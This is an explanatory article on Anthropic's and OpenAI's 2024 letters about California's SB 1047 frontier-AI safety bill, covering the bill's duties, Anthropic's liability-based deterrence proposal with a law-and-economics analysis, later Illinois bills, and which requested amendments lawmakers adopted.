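# Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2024 letters to California lawmakers on SB 1047

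## SB 1047 and the three letters of summer 2024

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes that those models might cause or help someone cause. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. That summer, two San Francisco companies that train such models, Anthropic (maker of Claude) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), sent state officials three letters about the bill. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if lawmakers made a long list of amendments. After they made some of them, the company told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill and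 asked for federal regulation instead.

### Which models, and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applies only to "covered models", which are those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A model made by fine-tuning a covered model, which means training it further on new data, also counts if the extra training uses at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million.

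From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency (GovOps) would have set the bill's thresholds for computing operations, but it could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have been adjusted only for inflation. Since the price of a given amount of computing tends to fall, the dollar thresholds would have kept the law limited to the biggest spenders, whatever operations thresholds GovOps set. In *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, Senator Scott Wiener's office described a system at the threshold as substantially more powerful than any then in existence, so lawmakers were writing for the next generation of models.

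The danger they had in mind goes by the name "critical harm", and it comes in four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone create or use
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, where the same conduct by a person would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
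- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill does not specify how many casualties count as "mass casualties". It excludes harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

### What a developer would have had to do

Most of a developer's duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by well-funded and expert attackers, and be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol (SSP) explaining how it would manage catastrophic risk over the model's whole life. Nearly everything else in the bill depended on this document. The SSP had to describe a testing procedure, the safeguards, the conditions for a full shutdown and how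 the plan could change, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed it. The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, publish the SSP with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the full version to the state Attorney General on request.

A second set of duties applied before a developer released a covered model or used it for anything other than training it, evaluating it or complying with the law. Use within the developer's own offices counted too. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records of the tests detailed enough for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It also had to take care that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained,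 the developer could not use or release the model.

Each year after that, the developer had to review its SSP and safeguards and, from January 1, 2026, hire an outside auditor and publish a redacted audit report. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the Attorney General, with the first one due within 30 days of release. That statement had to include an estimate of the risk that the SSP might fail even if everyone followed it. The developer also had to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds), within 72 hours if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm.

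The Attorney General could sue over violations. Fines for developers were capped at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those caps were $10 million and $30 million. The fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Even before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. Other parts of the bill protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing to train a covered model, and planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

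### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

SB 1047's requirements changed in August 2024, between Anthropic's first letter and the other two, but no version of the bill required proof that a model was safe.

In the July 3 version of SB 1047, the California Legislature used the standard of "reasonable assurance". An SSP had to be good enough that a developer who followed it could give reasonable assurance of not producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to name tests and test results sufficient for the same assurance. The Legislature defined reasonable assurance only by saying that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so developers had little guidance on what they did have to show.

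The August version replaced this with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* defined it as the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. Calvin was a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, so he had an interest in presenting the change as a clarification. He attributed the change to the fact that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. To guide the courts, the final text lists four considerations, none of them conclusive: the quality of the SSP, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks.

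The older standard concerned how much confidence the plan and the tests could justify in the model, while the newer one concerned the developer's conduct, which courts are more used to judging. How much the two would have differed in practice is hard to say, because the bill was vetoed and no court applied either. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm did not change with the standard. On its face, it applied in both versions however careful the developer had been.

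### The companies' own frameworks

SSPs resembled the voluntary policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, that several companies had already published by mid-2024. A company with such a framework tests each new generation of models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, and commits to stronger safeguards and security when a model reaches a set level of risk. In its July letter, Anthropic (2024) named four: its own Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the AGI Readiness Policy of Magic, a smaller AI company. It added that at the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety in May 2024, 16 companies including Anthropic had promised to publish such frameworks.

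Anthropic's safety policy, which it described as the first in the industry, was less than a year old. The company had applied it to two major product launches and reported that the first attempt "uncovered many ambiguities", despite months of drafting that involved its chief executive. In August, Anthropic (2024) told the governor that some companies still had no such policy, that others had been vague about theirs, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its plan or its test results.

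Supporters used the frameworks to argue that the bill asked for little. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, published by Senator Scott Wiener's office on the day of the Assembly vote, quoted him as saying that the measure "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) had made the same point more sharply in June, when its staff wrote that the required risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers "already claim to implement". Anthropic described a looser match than Wiener did, calling it "broadly similar in spirit". The difference matters because a company can rewrite a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and no state official can sue it over the contents.

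In its letter, OpenAI (2024) cited the voluntary commitments that the White House had secured from AI companies in July 2023 and international agreements such as the Seoul Declaration, but not its own Preparedness Framework. The Biden administration had signed on to the declaration, which is distinct from the promise the 16 companies made at the same summit.

### The bill's path, its friends and its opponents

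LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists ten amended versions of SB 1047 between its introduction in February and the final text in September. The law firm Orrick (2024) recorded that the Senate first passed the bill on May 21. The vote was 32–1. The bill then went through several Assembly committees, and the July 3 version was awaiting the Appropriations Committee when Anthropic wrote its first letter. That committee approved the bill on August 15 with a large set of amendments, some of which Anthropic had requested. Wiener told Pluribus News that the amendments did not reflect everything the company had asked for but that he believed they met its core concerns.

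The amended text appeared on August 19, and lawmakers amended it again on August 22. The Assembly passed the bill on August 28. Senator Scott Wiener's office gave the vote as 49–15, while Ghaffary (2024), reporting that evening, gave 41–9. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day by 29–9, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The bill reached Newsom on September 9, and he vetoed it on September 29.

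Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Its best-known scientific supporters were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, for work on machine learning. On August 7, they joined the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell in publicly calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology" (*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, 2024).

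Much of the technology industry opposed the bill, as did the California Chamber of Commerce. The opponents included the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress and the venture capital investors' association, NVCA (2024), which warned that the bill could stifle innovation. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, as ThePrint reported. Some of Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress also objected. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to him on August 7 (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), and she, Nancy Pelosi and other Californians in Congress spoke out against the bill that month. In a further letter, dated August 19, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the August amendments had improved the bill but still found "substantial problems" in how it worked.

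### Who wrote what to whom

In Sacramento, companies and associations usually state their position on a bill in a letter to its author or to the committee about to hear it. Committee staff then list the supporters and opponents in the analysis that members read before they vote. Conventional labels for these positions include "support," "oppose" and "support if amended," which means that the writer would back the bill only with stated changes.

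Anthropic's first letter took a "support if amended" position on the July 3 version of the bill. Hank Dempsey, the company's state and local policy lead, sent it on July 23 to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, and copied Wiener. Dempsey wrote that Anthropic would support the bill if lawmakers adopted all of the amendments it proposed, but "may or may not" support it if they adopted only some.

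Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sent the second letter on August 21 to Governor Newsom, who would sign or veto the bill. It addressed the version that had emerged from the Appropriations Committee. The subject line includes neither "support" nor "oppose", and Amodei wrote that the company was "not certain" of its favorable judgment, so calling the letter an endorsement overstates his position.

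OpenAI's letter bears the same date. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, addressed it to Wiener, marked it "oppose", and sent copies to Newsom, the leader of the state Senate and the members of the Assembly. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) reported the letter that afternoon. Kwon wrote of the bill "as currently written" without naming a version. He objected to the Board of Frontier Models, a supervisory body that the August amendments kept, and did not mention the Frontier Model Division, the new regulator that they removed. This suggests he was working from the August 19 text, as Amodei was. Both men wrote one day before lawmakers last amended the bill, so neither was commenting on the exact wording that reached the governor.

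## Anthropic's July letter and its case for liability over advance enforcement

In Anthropic's July letter, Hank Dempsey conceded that private companies lack adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, and that the law should therefore give them a reason to invest in safety and security. He also argued that the state should not decide what a good safety plan contains. Most of the letter concerns how one law could accommodate both points.

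### From weak incentives to a deterrence approach

Dempsey expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, either through people misusing them to build weapons or through the models acting destructively on their own. He said private incentives were too weak to address this danger but did not explain why. The usual explanation in economics is that a developer collects the revenue from a new model, while strangers bear most of the losses from a disaster. Competition adds to the problem, since a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

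Dempsey reported that Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy had worked, and that such a policy was a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model. Based on this experience, he thought SB 1047 should keep three elements: frontier AI companies should have a plan, the public should get honest information about how the plan works, and companies should have an incentive to make it effective. He called these the bill's "safety core" and blamed much of the opposition on provisions outside it.

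The most important of those provisions was pre-harm enforcement. As Dempsey read the July version, the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose plan or tests fell below the bill's standards, even if nobody had been hurt. Developers would also have had to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. He granted that this might suit a mature industry, but argued that AI safety researchers were still working out best practices, so the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and companies would then spend their effort on measures that did little good. He had similar doubts about the Frontier Model Division, whose officials would have had a broad, vague mandate and no experience of building frontier models. He warned that, depending on their opinions or politics, these officials might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as the large companies.

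His alternative, the deterrence approach, had three parts:

1. A company training a model that cost more than $100 million would have to write and publish an SSP, but the state would not dictate or enforce what was in it.
2. Before any harm occurred, the state would only make sure that companies published their SSPs and told the truth about following them.
3. If a catastrophe occurred, and a company's SSP had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to it, the company would share liability, even if someone else had used the model to cause the harm.

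Dempsey's detailed amendments would have left the state with somewhat more power than this outline suggests. The state could also have sued a company that failed to carry out its own SSP. It could have acted against an imminent catastrophic risk to the public, such as the planned release of a plainly dangerous model, without waiting for deaths. But it could not have sued a company merely because its plan was poor.

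Dempsey expected this arrangement to use developers' knowledge of their own technology and to let them change their methods faster than a legislature can change a statute. He also thought it should appeal to honest skeptics of catastrophic risk, who could choose not to guard against dangers they did not believe in, "at their own peril".

### The laptop comparison

Makers of general-purpose tools are not usually liable for their customers' crimes, but Dempsey argued that AI developers should be. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan and carry out a mass attack, he wrote, courts would rightly not hold the manufacturer responsible, because it has no realistic way to prevent the misuse. In his view, AI developers differ because their systems are intelligent, and developers can in principle train them to avoid destructive behavior and to resist people who want to use them for it. He concluded that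 developers have a duty to investigate potentially catastrophic uses of their models and to take reasonable measures to prevent them.

This argument makes the duty depend on the ability to prevent harm, so the words "in principle" are important. If determined users can get around a model's training, the developer's position becomes more like the laptop maker's. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also watch for suspicious requests and cut off a customer, which a laptop maker cannot do after the sale. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control, but the duty to investigate would apply before it chose to publish them.

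An opponent could replace the laptop with a chemistry textbook. A textbook author can prevent some misuse by leaving out dangerous material, yet few people would want the author to pay damages if a reader built a weapon. The ability to prevent harm therefore can't by itself create the duty. A defender of Dempsey's position could answer that a chatbot, unlike a textbook, works with one person at a time, corrects that person's mistakes and can refuse to continue when the person mentions a plan to kill people. SB 1047's exception for information available elsewhere also answered part of the objection.

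Dempsey presented the bill mostly as a way to strengthen and clarify tort law, under which injured people sue those who harmed them. A careless defendant can often argue that a criminal's deliberate act was the real cause of the injury. The deterrence approach would have made it harder for AI developers to argue this. It would also have given courts some evidence, since Dempsey saw published SSPs as a record of what each company believed reasonable care required.

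### What the economics of accidents implies

The choice between suing companies after an accident and regulating them beforehand is an old subject in law and economics. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, gave the classic account, which appeared in a journal the following year. Steven Shavell, a professor at Harvard Law School, compared the two methods on four points:

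- whether the state or the private party knows more about the risk
- whether the party could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- what each method costs to administer

Dempsey's case rests mainly on his view that companies had better knowledge, and partly on administration, since his approach needed no new agency. His case is harder to make on ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit. Shavell concluded that society is broadly right to leave ordinary accidents mainly to liability and to directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. An AI catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 describes looks much more like those hazards than like an ordinary accident.

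In a companion paper, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, worked through the comparison mathematically. A firm spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as the firm spends more, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. An accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm chooses the x that minimizes the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

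x + p(x) × h

A firm facing liability makes a different calculation. It has assets y, and victims sue it with probability q, so it minimizes:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets, because the firm cannot pay more than it has. If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are equal and the firm takes the right amount of care; otherwise it takes too little.

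Regulation goes wrong because Shavell's regulator knows how much harm firms might do on average but can't tell one firm from another. It therefore sets a single standard, which demands too much of the safer firms and too little of the more dangerous ones. Shavell found that it is generally best for society to combine regulation with liability. The regulator can then set a fairly low minimum, because the prospect of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than it requires. Liability alone is best only if firms are certain to be sued and can pay for the worst harm they might cause. If liability gives firms weak enough incentives, adding it to regulation achieves nothing.

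The deterrence approach would have combined liability with a requirement that companies publish plans and be truthful about them. But it set no minimum for what the plans contained, and Shavell's result favors going without a minimum only under conditions that AI developers probably don't meet.

This is a problem for the letter but doesn't refute it. Shavell assumed that the regulator knows how much safety each dollar of precaution buys and lacks only the facts about individual firms. Dempsey made the more basic complaint that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so a regulator could set a standard that costs a great deal and prevents nothing. But the companies were in much the same position, and a company can't learn which precautions work from the threat of a lawsuit. Dempsey's argument therefore also assumes that companies will learn faster than the state. That is plausible, since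 they build the models and run most of the tests, but a state agency that received the test results could narrow the gap.

Companies may also learn less from lawsuits over catastrophes than from lawsuits over ordinary accidents. Car makers have learned from thousands of crashes and the court cases that followed. If AI catastrophes are rare, AI companies will have few judgments to learn from, and even one catastrophe would do great harm.

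Shavell also considered a case in which firms misjudge the danger and the regulator knows better. A firm that underestimates the risk takes even less care than its limited assets would lead it to take. This applies to the honest skeptics in Dempsey's letter. A company that sees no chance of a catastrophe doesn't expect to pay for one, so liability gives it no reason to act. Dempsey offered the skeptics' freedom as an advantage of his approach, but the public would share the risk.

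Shavell noted that victims may not sue when a harm is widely spread or hard to trace to its source. An AI catastrophe would surely bring lawsuits, but they might be hard to win. Under Dempsey's proposal, whoever sued would have to show that the company's plan fell short and that this materially contributed to the disaster. If a terrorist had used a chatbot, a textbook and a skilled accomplice, lawyers could argue for years over how much the chatbot had contributed.

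### A hypothetical firm that cannot pay

Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything a court might order it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. The utility can lose at most $100 million, so it may build a plant it shouldn't, or spend too little on safety.

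The same arithmetic applies to AI developers. Consider a hypothetical firm with $10 billion in assets, whose next model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A safety measure that halved that chance would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain $500 million. But the firm can lose only its $10 billion. If it is liable for any disaster it causes, the measure would reduce its expected liability from $100 million to $50 million, so the firm would gain $50 million, a tenth of what society gains.

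That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The deterrence approach is closer to negligence, under which only a careless firm pays. Shavell showed that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable. If courts regarded the safety measure as part of reasonable care, adopting it would cut the hypothetical firm's expected liability from $100 million to zero.

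| | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with the measure | Gain from the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Firm under strict liability | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Firm under negligence | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |

So the July proposal would have done better than the strict-liability figures suggest, but it would still have left a large gap between what benefits society and what the firm has a financial reason to buy. If the measure cost $200 million, buying it would benefit society, but the firm would lose money under either rule. For the threat of liability to justify every worthwhile measure of this kind, the firm would need $50 billion in assets under negligence and the full $100 billion under strict liability.

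Negligence, unlike strict liability, can also lead the firm to build a model whose expected harm exceeds its benefits. Once the firm has taken reasonable care, the remaining $500 million of expected harm falls on other people, so the firm has no reason to count it when deciding whether to build the model.

The size of the gap depends on the size of the disaster. The lowest dollar figure for critical harm in SB 1047 was $500 million. A firm with $10 billion could pay that in full, so its limited assets would not weaken its incentives to prevent harm on that scale. Limited assets would weaken the incentives of a start-up that had spent most of its money on a $100 million training run, and of nearly any firm facing the worst disasters that the bill's supporters had in mind.

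### Insurance, reputation and what regulators know

Insurance could close the gap. At a fair price, $100 billion of coverage for the hypothetical firm would cost 1 percent, or $1 billion. If the insurer could check that the firm had adopted the safety measure, the price would fall to $500 million, and the firm's saving would equal society's gain.

But the firm has little reason to buy the policy. Its own assets cover only the first $10 billion of losses, so nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Shavell found in 1986 that firms with limited assets may rationally refuse insurance for this reason. Under a negligence rule, the firms in his model bought none, because taking care was a cheaper way to avoid paying. He added that cautious firms might buy some if they were unsure how a court would judge their conduct, which fairly describes an AI developer's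 position.

The state could require developers to carry insurance. In a later article on minimum asset requirements, Shavell found that firms may have stronger incentives to reduce risk if they must put a certain level of assets or insurance at stake. Dempsey proposed neither requirement. He also asked lawmakers to remove mentions of criminal penalties, which might have deterred executives even where their company could not pay. Compulsory insurance would have answered much of the limited-assets objection to the deterrence approach, provided that some insurer could pay $100 billion and judge whether a developer was being careful. If the insurer couldn't judge this, Shavell's analysis suggests that coverage might make developers less careful, because the insurer would pay for their mistakes.

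An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more hopeful about private insurers. It starts from the premise that regulation takes costly information, expertise and motivation, and that government regulators are not, on average, better informed. Insurers, by contrast, lose money when they misjudge a risk. Yet an insurer of AI developers would face the same problem that Dempsey raised about the state, because when best practice is a matter of research, the insurer doesn't know what to check either. It also has few past disasters on which to base its prices.

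Reputation gives companies another reason to take care. A developer whose model had helped to kill thousands of people would lose customers, staff and investors, whether or not anyone won a lawsuit. Suppose the hypothetical firm would lose $20 billion in future business, beyond the assets a court could seize. Halving the risk would then be worth another $100 million to it. Under negligence, this would raise the firm's total gain to $200 million, still well short of society's $500 million. Reputational damage is a stronger incentive when the public knows whom to blame, so the honesty requirements in the safety core have some value of their own.

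Dempsey's strongest reply is that the regulator may not know which precautions work. The hypothetical case assumes that everyone knows the measure will halve the risk. If the state instead required a $200 million measure that did nothing, society would lose money, and the firm might have less to spend on something useful. Whether the state should set minimum standards therefore depends on whether anyone knows of precautions that work well enough to require. That can change from year to year, so an argument for flexibility that was good in 2024 may not hold later.

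### Plans that companies can rewrite

Under the deterrence approach, a company could weaken its own plan. Dempsey wanted companies to be free to revise their SSPs as they learned, but a company could also revise its plan because following it had become expensive or a competitor was catching up. The state would have had no power to object as long as the company published the new version and followed it.

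Anthropic later showed how this can happen. On February 24, 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, a thorough rewrite built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. That month, the news site Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

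One argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while its rivals carry on, the world may be no safer, and the most careful company may lose its influence over the others. Outsiders could also learn more from the roadmaps and risk reports than from the older policy. Dempsey said in 2024 that companies needed room to iterate, and the rewrite can be read as an example of that.

Still, a promise to pause matters most when pausing would put a company at the greatest disadvantage, as in a close race. The rewrite supports Dempsey's premise that private incentives are inadequate but weakens his case for letting companies decide what their plans contain. If the July proposal had been law, the change would have been legal, and Anthropic would have faced consequences only if a catastrophe had followed and a court had found that the new policy fell short of best practices in a way that contributed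 to it. The victims' lawyers could have cited the old pledge as evidence that the company knew of a safer course. But the threat of liability would have been weak for a disaster whose damages far exceeded what the company could pay, for the reasons given above.

Dempsey's proposal also gave companies a reason to promise less. The state could sue a company for failing to carry out its own plan, so each specific commitment would have added a way to break the law. A vague plan would have been hard to violate, and it would have created legal risk only after a catastrophe, when a court compared it with best practice. Even that comparison could become ineffective if all the leading companies weakened their plans together. American courts do not have to accept an industry's customs as reasonable care, but a judge with no better standard might rely on them heavily.

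A general decline in companies' SSPs would also have affected SB 1047, because courts applying it would have compared those policies. But the bill itself would have imposed a duty of reasonable care and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and a company could not have removed those requirements by editing its own policy.

### The Illinois bills of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI took opposite sides on an Illinois bill that would have changed how publishing a safety plan affects a company's liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), State Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on February 4. It would have protected a developer from liability for critical harms caused by a frontier model if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly in causing them and had published an SSP and a transparency report. A developer could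 also have qualified by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety and security requirements or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

The text on the Illinois General Assembly's website defines a frontier model as one that passes either of SB 1047's initial thresholds, for operations or for computing cost. SB 1047 generally required both, so the Illinois protection would have covered more models than the California duties. Munis (2026) explained in April, in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, that the protection applied to death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would have covered cases in which a model helped someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

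OpenAI supported the bill. A spokesperson said the bill's approach reduced the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of US state and local government relations, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 was consistent with its July letter. Dempsey had wanted courts to treat a poor SSP as a reason to hold a company liable after a catastrophe, whereas SB 3444 would have let a company use a published SSP in its defense. If the hypothetical firm with $10 billion had published the required documents and been careless but not reckless, its expected liability would have been zero whether or not it took the safety measure. Limited assets reduce the incentive to take care, but the bill would have removed that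 incentive for every developer that met its conditions, including those rich enough to pay damages.

Two law professors told Munis that giving companies legal protection for publishing their safety plans was a bad exchange, though supporters could say the protection gives companies a reason to publish. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who had worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, objected that companies would get near-total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Munis reported that the bill had no means of enforcing the plans. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind for highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness set the bar very low. Compared with the rule Lior described, Anthropic's 2024 proposal was also fairly mild, because a company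 with a sound plan would have owed nothing.

Anthropic backed another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), which would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection. It would also have required the state Attorney General to set up a way to report safety incidents. According to Munis, developers would have been liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

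SB 3444 did not advance. On May 22, the Senate returned it to the Assignments Committee, where it had started in February (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). By then both companies were supporting a third bill, SB 315, which passed that month by 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

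Illinois's SB 315 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors each year to check that they comply with it. Only the state Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $3 million per violation. Lawmakers amended the bill after requests from several parties, including Anthropic. According to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, the amendments clarified that the bill created no civil liability. Victims of a catastrophe would therefore have to rely on existing tort law. Anthropic supported the bill, although in 2024 it had asked California to rely on liability and limit advance enforcement.

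## What Anthropic asked lawmakers to change and what they changed

In Anthropic's letter, Dempsey turned the deterrence approach into fifteen proposed edits to the July 3 text: six main changes and nine that he called minor. A few contain two separate requests, so the table below has 18 rows. It compares each request with the final text that the California Legislature sent to Governor Newsom in September. "Partly adopted" means that lawmakers moved toward the request but did not fully meet it.

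| Anthropic's request | Outcome | What the final bill did | Section |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit legal action before harm to missing, ignored or misdescribed SSPs and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted | Fines on developers generally need harm or an imminent threat; injunctions do not | 22606(a) |
| Leave the content of the SSP to the company | Refused | Sets nine requirements for the content | 22603(a)(3) |
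| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted | Lists it among four factors | 22606(b) |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted | Drops the division but keeps the board above it | 11547.6 |
| Let GovOps raise the thresholds for covered models | Partly adopted | Lets GovOps move the operations thresholds either way, but not the dollar ones | 11547.6(d) |
| Drop the uniform-pricing rule | Adopted | Drops it | Formerly 22605 |
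| Drop customer checks by computing providers | Refused | Keeps them | 22604 |
| Limit whistleblower rules to false statements about the SSP and failures to follow it | Refused | Also protects reports of dangerous models when nobody has broken a law | 22607(a) |
| Expect less exact and reproducible test plans | Partly adopted | Asks for the details before release instead of before training | 22603(a)(3), (b)(2) |
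| Make clear that outsiders can test a model the developer has not yet assessed | Adopted | Exempts "reasonable evaluation" | 22603(b) |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Adopted | Replaces the sworn certificate with a signed statement | 22603(f), (h) |
| Exclude authorized US military and intelligence operations from critical harm | Partly adopted | Exempts work only where the duties conflict with a federal contract | 22603(j) |
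| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused | Keeps it | 22602(g)(1)(D) |
| Have companies publish a redacted SSP instead of filing it with the new regulator | Adopted | Requires this, and lets the Attorney General see the full text | 22603(a)(7) |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Partly adopted | Relieves contractors of paperwork but still forbids retaliation | 22607 |
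| Cover a fine-tuned model only if the tuning cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original, whichever is greater | Partly adopted | Uses $10 million alone | 22602(e) |
| Replace deletion of model weights with secure storage | Partly adopted | Mentions neither | 22606(a) |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Refused | Keeps 72 hours | 22603(g) |

### Fines, injunctions and the content of plans

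The most important change concerned what the state could do before anyone was hurt. The July 3 text let the Attorney General seek a fine for any violation from 2026 onward, even if it caused no harm. A court could grant an injunction only if the model had injured someone, caused loss or theft of property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final text allowed fines against developers for breaking their safety duties only if there was harm or an imminent threat, and it removed the condition on injunctions.

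Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, said the new injunction rule moved closer to ordinary California law, under which courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. He called that standard high but possible to meet. If he was right, the change was smaller than it looks. But the July text stated a condition that a developer could cite, while the final text left the decision to judges.

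If a developer had spent $200 million on computing to train a model and broken the law for the first time in 2026, the state's options would have depended heavily on which of the three versions was in force.

| What happened | July 3 bill | Anthropic's proposal | Final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poor SSP, faithfully followed, with no harm or imminent threat | Fine of up to $20 million | No action | Injunction possible, no fine |
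| A sound SSP that the company did not follow, with no harm or imminent threat | Fine of up to $20 million | State could sue | Injunction possible, no fine |
| A poor SSP, faithfully followed, that led to $1 million of property damage | Fine of up to $20 million, injunction possible | No action | Fine of up to $20 million, injunction possible |

In the first case, lawmakers compromised with Anthropic. The second case is odder, because the amended bill may have been more lenient than Anthropic wanted. Dempsey wanted the state to keep its power to act against a company that ignored its own plan, though he did not say what the penalty should be. The final bill ruled out a fine for this.

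The last row is based on the wording of the new condition. It allowed fines for any bodily harm or property damage that a violation caused, even if the damage was below the $500 million minimum for a critical harm. Dempsey had asked for state action only over the SSP itself or an imminent catastrophic risk, so the amendment left companies exposed to fines for much smaller accidents than he had in mind.

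Dempsey's least successful request was that companies decide what goes into an SSP. The July bill had ten requirements for the document's content, and the final bill had nine. A developer still had to describe protections that would satisfy its duty of reasonable care. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the bill did not prescribe particular ways to achieve cybersecurity or carry out a shutdown, so supporters could fairly argue that developers had plenty of freedom in choosing their protections. But a court could still find those protections inadequate before they had failed, which Dempsey had tried to prevent.

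This also affects how much he gained from the clause on SSP quality. He wanted courts to consider the quality of a company's plan when deciding who should pay after a catastrophe. Lawmakers adopted his test in section 22606(b), but it applies whenever a court decides whether a developer took the care that the bill required. That includes suits for an injunction before any harm, the kind of enforcement he opposed.

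### What replaced the regulator

Under the July text, the Frontier Model Division would have issued safety standards, reviewed companies' yearly certificates, published anonymized incident reports, advised on AI emergencies and charged developers fees to pay for its work. The August amendments removed the division from the bill, along with the power to charge fees. Calvin wrote that its three most important jobs went to GovOps: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors.

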